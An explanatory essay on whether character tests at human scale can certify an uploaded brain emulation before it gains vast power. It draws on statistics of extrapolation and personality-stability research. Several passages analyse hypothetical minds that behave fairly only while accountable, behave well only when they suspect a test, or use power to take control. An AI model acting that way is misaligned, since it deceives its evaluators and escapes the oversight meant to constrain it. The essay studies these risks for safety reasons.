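# Whether character measured at human scale predicts conduct at vast power and speed

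## Certifying an uploaded mind before giving it power

An upload is a mind produced by emulating a particular person's brain on a computer. To make one, scientists would preserve the brain, record its neurons and their connections in fine detail, and run a model of it on a computer. If the model were accurate, the upload would remember the person's childhood, share their opinions and get angry at the same things. Nobody has made an upload, but economists, philosophers and AI researchers have written about them for decades, in large part because an upload might come to hold more power than any human ever has. One precaution would be to choose a good person, perhaps improve them further, test the result, and hand over power only if the tests go well. However, it is unclear whether the tests would predict what the upload did afterwards.

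Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Unlike the diary model, an emulation ought to do in a new situation what the original person would have done, though that doesn't mean anybody knows what that would be.

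The technology is still far from emulating a human brain. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains, and models of a small worm that reproduce some of its behaviours. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes, the electrical pulses neurons use to signal. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons guesses that the first human model will arrive in the late 2040s but says it could take another 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo that quotes this guess, says that AI able to do most of the research could shorten the wait, though it would still be at least a year because preparing and scanning tissue takes months no matter who plans the work.

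Inaccurate copying is a separate worry. Most existing models hold the connections between neurons fixed and so cannot learn, and according to the memo, a model with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble the original person after long use of a drug, recognisably similar but with a different temperament. A person's good character could therefore be lost during uploading, before any test began. Even if the copy were perfect, the problem with testing would remain, and it is easier to see when the engineering problems are set aside.

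### Leaving human scale

Human scale here means the range of speed, lifespan, numbers and power in which people have been observed so far. An upload could fall outside that range in every respect. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a discussion of the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, explains that faster hardware would let an upload think faster than a biological person, and that its owners could copy it like any other file. A single uploaded brain could then become a large population of very fast thinkers. An upload would also have no body to age.

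An uploaded mind could gain power simply by being copied. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a government that saves a mind with whatever loyalties it has at that moment, then staffs its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies, perhaps one for each of the other residents. Shulman notes that such a government could enforce either a liberal constitution or permanent totalitarianism. Which one it enforced would depend heavily on the copied mind's character, and any flaw that testers had missed would be present in every copy.

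The 2026 memo estimates that one of the first uploads would need about 20,000 of the graphics chips on which AI companies train their models, at roughly $40,000 an hour, and could run at up to about five times human speed. One percent of the world's AI hardware in 2027 would support around fifty of them. These figures assume current chips and a brain model that keeps most of its biological detail, and the memo does not reach an estimate of how far engineers could later compress such a model. The figures suggest that people would probably test uploads while they were few, slow and closely watched, and then rely on the result after all three had changed.

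### Improving a character and testing it

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way, such as punctuality or quickness to take offence, that differs between people. Character means a person's morally relevant traits and values, such as honesty, fairness and concern for others. Moral enhancement means deliberately altering a mind to improve its character. Engineers could attempt this on an upload by editing its software as well as by persuasion. Shulman imagines them testing edits that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes on thousands or millions of copies, then using the copies that did best as the template for the next round and deleting the rest. He focuses mainly on productivity but says the same methods could produce trusted motives. He expects most such edits to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill.

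The reading-group post *Superintelligence 22*, on a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, questions how finely anyone could steer a character this way. A virtual drug might make an upload calmer or kinder, but it is hard to believe that a drug could correct an upload's slightly mistaken idea of human happiness. A commenter adds that brains are robust against the troubles animals meet, such as ageing and internal bleeding, but that evolution had no reason to protect them against an editor with access to every part.

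To certify a mind is to decide, based on earlier tests, that it may have power. For an upload, the tests might begin with questionnaires, in which the candidate rates how true statements such as "I would return money that nobody could trace to me" are of them. Questionnaires are cheap and allow comparison with thousands of other people, but a candidate who wants the job can usually tell which answer will look good. The candidate has less control over reports from acquaintances. Former spouses, subordinates and rivals have seen the candidate tired, angry and losing, but they know only what the candidate had occasion to do in front of them.

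Behavioural tests tempt the candidate instead of relying on descriptions. The tester leaves open a chance to cheat, or stages an offer to join a conspiracy, and watches what the candidate does. Uploads would be unusually good subjects for this. A tester could restore the same saved state repeatedly, vary one detail each time, and face a candidate with no memory of the earlier trials, which no psychologist has ever been able to do. The tester could also examine several decades of the candidate's debts, promises and treatment of staff, all with real stakes and most from before the candidate knew that anyone would be assessing them. Shulman's own list is psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software, the last of which has no counterpart in ordinary vetting.

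Enhancing an uploaded mind's character makes that character harder to certify. The life record and the acquaintances' reports describe the person before the enhancement. The more the engineers changed the character, the less this evidence applies to the upload, yet a small change would achieve little. The remaining tests become less reliable when engineers breed from the copies that score best on them, because this selects for whatever raises the score, and good character is only one of the things that does. The engineers would need to certify the final upload on tests that had played no part in shaping it.

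### The hopeful case and the worried case

The first reason for hope is that an upload of a decent person already dislikes cruelty and understands what a promise is, and nobody had to define either. Bostrom calls the strategy of building on such a mind "augmentation". *Superintelligence 14*, another post from the same reading group, summarises it as beginning with a creature that already has desirable motives and making it smarter, instead of designing good motives from nothing. Bostrom presents augmentation as one option among several and does not vouch for it.

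Shulman suggests that people shape the character of the first uploads "through careful selection, testing, and cultivation", because competition among uploads might otherwise favour quite inhuman values. To address the worry that copies would change their values as they gained experience, Shulman proposes that each copy agree beforehand to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by a fresh copy of the tested state. A reader commenting on a much gloomier essay expects that researchers who could read and edit every part of an emulated brain in a laboratory could get something far better aligned with human interests than a relatively unknown artificial network. The same reader calls the idea dystopian and would accept it only in an emergency.

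The gloomier essay, *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI, alignment and ethics, argues that having human values doesn't make someone safe, since Joseph Stalin had them too. A person can want all the usual human things for themselves and care very little whether anyone else gets them, which is common enough that societies have police and locks. The essay argues that ordinary people behave tolerably because others of about equal strength can restrain them, and that even mildly superhuman abilities would upset that balance. Stalin is a weak example against certification, though, since a competent examiner would have turned him down. The essay's more troubling claim is that even a very moral person might become an autocrat who manages everyone's lives for their own good. Its evidence for this is the general record of autocrats, which it concedes may be a biased sample. Deciding whether power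 changes people or merely attracts a certain kind requires evidence from psychology and history.

The 2026 memo raises a similar doubt on different grounds. It says it is not obvious that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in the extremely unusual circumstances it would meet, and that researchers can already see more of what goes on inside large language models than inside people.

Hanson belongs to neither camp. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog, he argues that shared and tested values would have greater drawbacks than Shulman supposes. Evolution and culture have long shaped human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, perhaps mental agility. Property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the same benefits among uploads with fewer drawbacks. Hanson applies this to humans too, in a passage that *Superintelligence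 22* quotes. Someone choosing a country to retire to wants low prices and safety from theft, and need not care much how the inhabitants would answer a values survey. People should likewise want law-abiding machines more than machines with the right values.

If Hanson is correct, certification matters much less, because the law would constrain how uploads behave. But somebody must be able to enforce the law. The Scientific American article objects that uploads clever enough to run the economy should also be clever enough to take the investment income on which Hanson expects biological people to live. A disposition to obey the law when nobody can enforce it is part of character, so for the most powerful upload, Hanson's proposal seems to bring back the question it was meant to avoid.

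### The sceptical argument

The worried case predicts that uploads with great power would often behave badly. A sceptic can claim less than that and still reject certification:

1. Certification infers an upload's later conduct from tests at human scale.
2. The later conditions, with their different speed, numbers and power, lie outside the range that those tests cover.
3. An inference from inside a tested range to outside it is justified only if the testers know of something that governs conduct in both places and stays the same across the change.
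4. Nobody knows of anything of that kind for character.
5. Therefore certification gives no justified prediction of how the upload will behave once it has power.

The conclusion is about what testers can know, and it does not rule out that the upload has an excellent character. Nor does it rule out other kinds of assurance, meaning justified grounds for confidence about later conduct, such as outside limits on what the upload can do.

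The direct observation of software that Shulman describes challenges premise 1, because inspectors who could read an upload's motives in its code would not be inferring later conduct from earlier conduct. Nobody can currently do this with a brain, and Hanson doubts that values are separate enough from the rest of a large mind for an inspector to pick them out. Even if inspectors could read a motive, they would be reading it at human scale, so a sceptic could still ask whether it predicts conduct at vast power and speed.

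Premise 2, that the later conditions are outside the tested range, is open to challenge because an upload's whole world is software. Testers could build a false world in which the candidate governs a country and observe its conduct. The candidate would have to find that world convincing, because one that suspects a test has a reason to behave well that will later disappear. Testers could also raise its real power a little at a time and test again at each step, so that they only ever had to predict its conduct slightly beyond the conditions already tested. This helps only if trouble would show at the step where it began. Shulman's short-lived copies would stay within the tested range of experience, since a copy that runs for a day never gets older than the minds the testers examined, but a short life does not keep a copy's power within the tested range.

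People also dispute premise 3, usually because they think it is too strict. Voters and appointment boards constantly give people power without knowing of anything in them that will stay fixed, and some of those choices go well. Sceptics reply that many people have already served as judges, so a board appointing a new one can draw on a record of how similar people behaved in the post. An astronomer predicting an eclipse a thousand years ahead has no such record for that date and relies on a law of gravity that will still hold. The first uploaded mind to rule would have no predecessors, and it is unclear what we could rely on to predict its conduct as the astronomer relies on the law of gravity.

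Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. One candidate for the missing constant is personality, if traits are as stable as many psychologists think and if they predict what people do. Another is a settled commitment to certain values, which a person might carry into any office. Uploads add a third candidate that no human being can offer, the saved state. Engineers can check, bit by bit, that the mind they installed in the ministry is the one they tested in the laboratory. This is a better constant than psychology has ever had to work with. But it fixes how the mind responds to each possible course of experience, and the tests sampled those responses only at human scale.

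## Predicting outside the range of what was tested

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument allows predictions beyond the tested range only where testers know of something that stays constant. Statisticians have had to predict beyond their data for decades, in medical trials, spam filtering and lamp life-testing, and their results help settle whether the premise is too strict.

The support of a set of tests is the range of situations that have some chance of coming up in them. Testers interpolate when they predict conduct within the range they tested and extrapolate when they predict it beyond that range. A distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the tests and those in later use. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) points out that some shifts change only how often each situation occurs,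 while others change the support itself. A judge who moves to a court with more fraud and fewer burglaries faces the first kind, while an upload that leaves human scale faces the second, because it meets situations that had no chance of coming up in the tests.

More trials reduce sampling error, which is easy to confuse with the error from extrapolating to untested situations. If a candidate cheats in 2 percent of the tested situations, 100 trials have a 13 percent chance of missing it. Ten thousand trials would estimate the rate closely, but only for the kinds of situations tested.

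Personnel psychologists face a problem that looks similar when they try to find out how well a hiring test predicts performance at work. They often have performance ratings only for the people an employer hired, most of whom scored well, and this narrow spread of scores makes the correlation between score and performance come out too low. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, call this range restriction, meaning that the sample has a narrower range of scores than the applicants on whom the employer will use the test. According to *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, the standard corrections assume that performance rises with score in a straight line and scatters equally around that line at every score. These corrections extrapolate from the people hired to the people turned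 away, but the extrapolation is small because the job stays the same, and an employer who doubted the result could check it by hiring some low scorers.

Researchers have made mistakes even in this small step. Sackett and colleagues found that researchers had for decades used large corrections suited to studies of applicants in studies of existing staff, where they were usually much too big. Their revised estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance is 0.31, down from 0.51.

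### Reweighting the tests for a new post

When only the proportions of different kinds of cases change, testers can often correct for it without running another trial. Suppose an upload was tested on requests for money, with 80 percent coming from strangers and 20 percent from friends. It decided unfairly on 1 percent of the strangers' requests and 10 percent of the friends', so its overall rate was 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8 percent. If half the requests in its actual job will come from friends, the expected rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5 percent.

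Write p_test(x) for the share of situations of kind x in the tests, p_use(x) for their share in the post, and r(x) for the rate of unfair decisions in situations of that kind. The testers want to know

R_use = Σ p_use(x) · r(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by p_test(x) leaves the total unchanged and gives

R_use = Σ p_test(x) · w(x) · r(x), where w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x).

This is an average over the tests, with each result weighted by w(x). Strangers' requests get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and friends' requests 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The predicted rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 1% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 10% = 5.5 percent, about twice the rate in the tests.

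The calculation needs r(x) to be the same in the post as in the tests. Statisticians call a shift with this property a covariate shift, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines as a change in the inputs while the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. Even the mildest correction needs this assumption, which often fails with human subjects. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examined 680 studies at 65 sites, in which different laboratories tested the same hypotheses. Results still differed after adjustment for the measured differences between participants, but the size of those differences often put a limit on the size of the hidden ones. The participants were ordinary groups of people, and none had been given power on the scale of running a country.

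The method breaks down if the post also includes a third kind of request, in which nobody could ever find out how the upload decided. The tests included no such requests, so p_test(x) = 0 and calculating the weight requires dividing by zero. The testers could easily miss this, because their sum runs only over the tests and still produces a number. If secret requests make up 20 percent of the post, and strangers and friends 40 percent each, the sum is 0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.4 percent. The predicted rate falls from 5.5 to 4.4 percent because the sum leaves out the secret requests. The true rate could be anywhere from 4.4 to 24.4 percent, depending on what the upload does in secret. Fang and colleagues prove that the reweighted total understates the true risk whenever use includes situations outside the tests that carry any risk.

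Epidemiologists face the same problem when a trial leaves out some of the people they want to treat. In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) used a trial of text messages offering either home tests or clinic visits for sexually transmitted infections. They deleted the women from the data, then tried to predict the effect in a simulated clinic population that was 57 percent female. Reweighting the men's results can't show how women respond, so the researchers could restrict the question to men, assume that women respond as men do, or bring in outside knowledge about women. They checked these approaches against the deleted data. The third answered the original question accurately when the outside knowledge was good, but the first two did not.

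A certifier has three options. The first is to restrict the question and certify a mind only for roles like those it was tested in. The second is to assume that vast power doesn't change conduct, which is what the sceptic disputes. The third is to bring in outside knowledge, which would require a theory of what power does to a mind.

### Two candidates with the same record

Suppose candidate A is always fair. Candidate B is fair whenever others could hold B to account, and otherwise takes whatever B wants. In every test so far, somebody could have complained, checked the accounts or punished a cheat, so both candidates have passed every time.

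To learn which one they have, the testers should compare how probable the results are on each hypothesis. A passes a test of this kind with probability 1, and so does B. After n passes, Bayes' rule gives

odds of A over B = (odds beforehand) × (1/1)ⁿ.

Testers who began by thinking A nine times as likely as B should hold the same odds after a million passes. The tests have some value because the passes rule out a candidate who steals in front of auditors, but they can't tell A from B.

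Real conduct is noisier than this, and noise gives the testers some chance. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, study pairs of processes that nearly agree within a tested window. Suppose each trial gives a fairness score with random scatter σ, and that A's and B's expected scores typically differ by ε in the tested situations. The testers use some method to decide which candidate produced n scores. On whichever candidate the method handles worse, its chance of being right is at most

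Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero. If A and B do not differ at all in the tests, ε is zero and no method can guarantee better than a coin toss, however large n is. If ε is a hundredth of σ, the testers would need at least 160,000 trials to be right about 98 percent of the time. They could run that many on an upload restored from a saved state. So they might catch a B who gets slightly careless under weak supervision, but never one who is exactly as fair as A while anyone can object.

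A different kind of trial would distinguish candidate A from candidate B. The testers offer each candidate something desirable at another person's expense, when the candidate is sure that nobody will ever know. A refuses and B accepts. Like any staged test, this one works only if the deception is complete, and a refusal does not show whether the candidate was fully deceived.

Passing that trial would rule out B but not C, a candidate who is honest even in secret until C commands an army. For any finite set of tests, we can describe someone who would pass them all and behave differently afterwards. AI researchers call one version of this goal misgeneralization. Testers eventually have to stop and judge the remaining possibilities too far-fetched, and that judgement has to draw on what they know about minds.

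Testers can still choose where to test next. Aguilar and colleagues compared two ways of picking the right formula for a curve from a short list. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some of the data inside the window and checks each formula against it, found the right one in 81.3 percent of 300 trials. Checking the formulas against data just past the edge of the window found it every time. This works when the rival formulas start to give different predictions at the edge. Testers who loosened supervision slightly would expose a B who grows greedier as supervision weakens, but would miss one who stays scrupulous until it is gone.

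### A limit on how wrong the prediction can be

Computer scientists have asked how badly a predictor can do in a new domain, given how well it did in the old one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by somebody else. For certification, let S be the tested situations and T the later ones. Let h be a rule that predicts in which situations the candidate will act fairly, and H the set of rules the testers are willing to consider. Apart from an allowance for finite samples, the bound is

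ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

A rule's error rate in later situations is at most the sum of its error rate in the tests, half the divergence between the two sets of situations, and the lowest combined error that any single rule achieves on both.

The test results give the first term. The divergence d measures how differently S and T are spread over the situations in which two rules from H would disagree, and it runs from 0 to 2. Testers can estimate it from descriptions of the situations without knowing how the candidate behaves in any of them. They can't do this for the last term,

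λ = min [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)], taken over all rules h in H.

λ includes ε_T, the error in the later situations, which nobody can compute without seeing how the candidate behaves there. More tests in S improve only the estimate of ε_S. Ben-David and colleagues say that if λ is large, nobody can expect to find a good rule for the new domain from the old one alone. There is reason to think λ is small for spam, because people broadly agree on what spam is. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that even removing the divergence might not be enough, because λ would remain.

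Applying the bound to the two candidates helps explain λ. Suppose the candidate is really B and the testers predict "always fair". If a fraction q of later situations lack accountability, the prediction will be wrong in that fraction of cases. If H contains only "always fair" and "never fair", these rules disagree in every situation, tested or not, so the divergence is zero. λ then equals the whole error q, and the testers cannot see it. If they add the rule "fair only when accountable", one rule fits both domains perfectly and λ drops to zero. The divergence rises to 2q, and half of this, q, enters the bound. The testers can now see the danger, but only because somebody thought of B and they added its rule to H.

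### Whether a question lies beyond the data

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, propose a way for political scientists to recognise extrapolation without having to think of the right rival. They plot every observation as a point and take the convex hull, the smallest region with no dents that contains all the points. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Answering a question that falls inside the hull requires interpolation, and answering one outside it requires extrapolation.

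A statistical model will produce an answer in either case. King and Zeng's example is a linear model in which one more year of education adds $1,000 to a person's annual income, so that fifty more years add $50,000. They also prove why distance matters. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that agree at the centre of the data, X*, and whose slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. At a new point x, the gap between their predictions can be as large as

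(L₁ + L₂) · ‖x − X*‖,

so the room for disagreement grows with distance from the data. The proof assumes that neither model jumps. B's conduct does jump when accountability disappears, so a model of B could depart from a model of A by more than this limit allows.

King and Zeng found that a hypothetical switch to autocracy in Poland in 1990 fell inside the hull of their data. A similar switch in Canada in 1996 fell outside it, because no autocracy was enough like Canada in other respects. When they switched every full democracy in their data to an autocracy, and every autocracy to a full democracy, 71.6 percent of the resulting cases required extrapolation.

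If testers gave a candidate budgets of $1,000 to $9,000 and groups of 12 to 60 people, and the larger budgets always went with the larger groups, then $9,000 for 12 people is outside the hull, although each number is within its own range. A government with a budget of $1 trillion and 300 million citizens is outside both ranges. King and Zeng also measure distance by dividing the gap on each variable by that variable's range in the data, then averaging the results. A distance above 1 means a case is outside the hull. The distance from the largest test to the government is about 66 million. That overstates the gap, because conduct may well depend more on the order of magnitude than on each extra dollar. On a logarithmic scale the distance is about 9, which is still far outside.

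Testing one factor at a time leaves a similar gap. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies the case where only one factor at a time departs from its baseline in the training data, but all of them do in use. Suppose testers raise an upload's power to the planned level while keeping its speed and numbers ordinary, then do the same for speed and for numbers in turn. An upload with half the planned power, speed and numbers would be outside the convex hull of those tests.

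The hull test depends on which variables the testers record. If they record budgets and group sizes but not accountability, a small unsupervised post looks like interpolation. The test can also class too many cases as worrying extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that once data have more than about a hundred dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull, yet neural networks handle many of them well. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) replies that most new points do fall inside the hull when it is computed from the network's last layer of internal activity instead of the raw input. It also finds that closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

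Any day in a person's life is new if described in enough detail, yet friends still predict each other fairly well. Someone who defends certifying character at human scale could say that ruling a country differs greatly from running an office in money and headcount, but resembles it in the respects that determine how a fair person acts. To rely on this argument, they would have to know which respects those are.

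### Where extrapolation works

Sometimes people know a rule that also holds outside the tested range, and they can use it to predict accurately there. Aguilar and colleagues took 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun and used them to predict the orbital periods of 481 planets further out. A flexible neural network given each planet's distance and its star's mass was off by 6.9 percent inside the range and 79 percent outside. By Kepler's third law, the period varies with the distance to the power 1.5 and the star's mass to the power −0.5. Models that used this form were off by only 2 to 4 percent outside the range, because gravity works the same way there.

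Engineers rely on a similar constancy when they test lamps. They run the lamps hotter than normal to wear them out sooner, fit a model of how heat speeds up the wear, and calculate how long a lamp would last at ordinary temperatures. *Gamma Process Degradation Modeling and Performance-Driven Opportunistic Maintenance Optimization* (2026) states the underlying assumption for LEDs, that the failure mechanism stays the same at every level of stress. If strong heat melted a part that normally just fades, the hot tests would predict the wrong lifetime. Likewise, tests of an upload could mispredict its conduct, even if it always started from the same saved state, if great power or speed changed the mechanism behind that conduct. Certification would also be harder than lamp testing because engineers test under harsh conditions to predict for mild ones, whereas certification would test a mind with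 little power to predict what it would do with a great deal.

Premise 3 requires testers to understand the mechanism, which is slightly too strict. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2007) reports that engineers justify their extrapolations, "correctly or incorrectly", either with a physical model or by fitting past data and drawing on enough experience with similar units. The second justification can be sound even if nobody knows why the units behave alike. The premise should instead require good evidence that something stays the same, whether or not anyone can name it. This change helps a board that appoints judges, but not the first upload to hold vast power, which has no predecessors.

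The success of modern AI at handling new cases does not make a weaker premise sufficient either. Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a general forecasting model, a stretch of a sine wave, and it continued the wave with an error of about 9 percent. They then gave it a polynomial that closely matches a sine wave over that stretch but diverges sharply afterwards. TimesFM again continued it as a sine wave, this time with an error of nearly 100 percent. Its built-in bias towards waves helped in the first case and misled it in the second, and a user who saw only the original stretch could not have known which case they had. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) also concludes, on mathematical grounds, that extrapolation needs structural assumptions that tie the unseen cases to the observed ones.

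For character, the counterpart of Kepler's law would be a short list of features that decide whether a mind acts fairly, perhaps including whether it notices that somebody else has a claim, how much it cares, and what it would lose by honouring the claim. The tests would have to cover the full range of those features, including losses that only a ruler could face. The features would also have to combine in the same way to produce an act as power, speed and numbers grew, and showing this would require observing minds at more than one level of power. Accountability would be absent from the list for A but would outweigh everything else on it for B.

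A theory that got only part of the list right might make predictions worse. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues gave a network the correct transformations for only some of four interacting variables. Its error outside the tested range was between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 for a network given no transformations.

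## How stable personality is over a lifetime

Certification needs something about a person that stays constant, and personality is the most obvious candidate. If honesty lasts, a tester who measures it once learns something about the rest of that person's life. Psychologists have studied this by retesting the same people years or decades later, in one case after 63 years. They have found plenty of both stability and change, partly because they use "stability" to mean several different things.

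### Keeping one's place and keeping one's level

Rank-order stability is how far people keep their places relative to one another on a trait. Researchers test a group on two dates and express each person's score as z, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the group's average on that date. The stability is the correlation

r = average of z₁ · z₂ over everyone in the group.

It is 1 if everybody keeps exactly the same relative position, and 0 if the earlier scores are no guide to the later ones. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the average of the whole group. Individual change is a rise or fall in one person's own score. These can come apart completely, as some invented honesty scores show:

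| | At 30 | At 50, if everyone declines | At 50, if Ana and Emil swap scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Ben | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Chidi | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Dora | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Emil | 50 | 30 | 90 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Correlation with scores at 30 | | 1.0 | −0.6 |

If everyone loses 20 points, the correlation is 1.0, because the gaps between people haven't changed. A board with a pass mark of 65 would pass Ana, Ben and Chidi at age 30, but only Ana at age 50. If Ana and Emil swap scores instead, the average stays at 70, even though the most honest person in the group has become the least honest.

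A certifier needs to know how a candidate will change and how honest they will be, not how they will rank against others. Rankings are even less useful for uploads. If engineers staffed a government with copies of one mind and all the copies became less honest at the same pace, they would remain equally honest, so ranking them would not show the decline.

### Decades of retesting

Most of the research uses the Big Five, a set of broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness (warmth and cooperation), conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood) and openness to new ideas. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) collected 3,217 correlations from 152 studies and compared them at a common interval of 6.7 years. The average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college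 years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70.

The typical error in predicting someone's later position from their earlier one is √(1 − r²) standard deviations. For a fifty-year-old, with r = 0.74 over seven years, the error is 0.67, compared with 1 for a guess that ignores the earlier test. Testing therefore removes about a third of the error at fifty, but only about 5 percent in childhood, when r = 0.31.

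*Personality Stability and Change* (2022) updates these figures with studies published since 2005, covering 189 samples and 178,503 people for rank-order stability. Stability again rose through early life, but there was little evidence that it rose further after 25. The newer figures therefore give testers little reason to expect less change from a candidate of sixty than from one of thirty, though the older figures might have led them to prefer the older candidate on those grounds. Researchers disagree about whether stability falls in old age. Several studies found a fall, but a recent one with better methods did not. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) therefore re-examined the question with two large representative panels in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*.

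In the 2022 review, narrow and maladaptive traits were less stable than broad and adaptive ones. This finding is more awkward for certification, because a certifier is likely to care about something narrow, such as willingness to mislead subordinates, or something maladaptive, such as a tendency to hold grudges. The best stability figures are for traits like extraversion, which matter much less for certification.

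Correlations between personality tests also fall as the time between them grows. Damian and colleagues (2019) compared people's ratings of themselves about fifty years apart and found correlations of around 0.2. With a correlation of 0.2, knowing the earlier score reduces the error in predicting the later one by only 2 percent.

*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) covered the longest interval. Around 1950, teachers rated 1,208 Scottish children on six characteristics, including perseverance, conscientiousness and stability of moods. More than sixty years later, 174 of them rated themselves on the same six characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. None of the simple correlations between the ratings at the two ages was both positive and statistically significant, and the highest was 0.12.

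This result calls for caution because different people rated the participants at each date. Even when the participants and their friends or relatives rated the same characteristic at the same age, they agreed only moderately, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.48, so a teacher in 1950 and a spouse in 2013 could not be expected to agree closely. Using a model that allowed for differences between kinds of rater, Harris and colleagues estimated a stability of 0.26 for moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness, though the second estimate narrowly missed statistical significance and the model needed strong assumptions. The teachers had noticed something real, since earlier work on the same children found that each extra standard deviation of rated dependability was associated with a 23 percent lower risk of death up to age 66.

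Studies that begin in adulthood usually give higher figures. Harris and colleagues cite one in which 99 men took the same personality questionnaire in 1947 and 1977, and the correlations for its 13 scales ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. By contrast, they also cite a study of Hawaiian schoolchildren in which teachers' ratings correlated with the children's self-ratings forty years later at 0.25 for conscientiousness but only 0.08 for agreeableness, the Big Five trait closest to kindness. The adult figures are more relevant here because anyone uploaded to run a government would be an adult.

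### How far the average moves

Rank-order studies don't show whether everyone's personality is shifting in the same direction. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight panel studies of 166,971 people from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. It estimated the average level of each Big Five trait at every age from 15 to 90 and did the same for nearly thirty other variables, such as income and health.

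At age 90, average conscientiousness was 0.48 standard deviations higher than at 15, and personal income was 0.46 higher. Agreeableness and self-esteem each rose by 0.22, while extraversion fell by 0.78 and life satisfaction by 0.51. These net changes leave out the ups and downs along the way. Adding up every yearly change regardless of direction gives a total of 1.91 standard deviations for conscientiousness, and none of the non-personality measures changed significantly more.

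They also asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime. The respondents thought the Big Five changed less than health, finances, social life or measures such as self-esteem. A board that shared this belief would rely too heavily on an old assessment.

Some researchers think that the evidence for change is overstated. *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), a post on the researcher's blog Replication Index, looks at a representative German panel whose members answered the same 15 personality questions in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. Wright and colleagues used data from the same panel, and the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because their average rate of change for conscientiousness is 0.0064 standard deviations a year, or only 0.08 over twelve years. This average trend alone might change a candidate very little over twelve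 years of service at human speed. A group average over 75 years is also a poor guide to how much any one person changes.

Abbiati and Cerutti (2023), in *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, gave 244 students in Geneva a personality questionnaire at the start and end of a six-year medical course. The setting resembles certification, since many medical schools assess personal qualities when they select students. Rank-order stability ranged from 0.50 for agreeableness to 0.62 for openness. Agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations on average, but when Abbiati and Cerutti looked at students individually, they classed 84 percent as unchanged on this trait, 14 percent as higher and 1 percent as lower.

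The large average rise is compatible with so many "unchanged" students because the threshold for individual change is high. Researchers count a person as changed only if the difference between the two scores is larger than measurement error would usually produce. This depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from mood, wording or luck. If a test has a reliability of 0.7, a person has to move by

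1.96 × √2 × √(1 − 0.7) ≈ 1.5 standard deviations

before researchers can rule out error at the usual standard. Plenty of students could have become noticeably kinder without reaching it. A certifier who retested one official and found "no reliable change" could likewise have missed a serious decline.

### Honesty and other moral traits

The Big Five has no separate trait for honesty. HEXACO, a rival list of six traits, adds honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. In *Two-year stability and change among the honesty-humility, agreeableness, and conscientiousness scales*, Dunlop, Bharadwaj and Parker (2021) used a 100-question HEXACO test to follow 214 young Australians for two years, from their mid to late twenties. Participants mostly kept their order in honesty-humility, which had a rank-order stability of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for agreeableness and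 0.74 for conscientiousness. Their average level of honesty-humility rose slightly, by 0.19 standard deviations.

*Structure, stability, and mean-level change in adolescent HEXACO personality* (2025) reports that average honesty, agreeableness and conscientiousness fall during adolescence.

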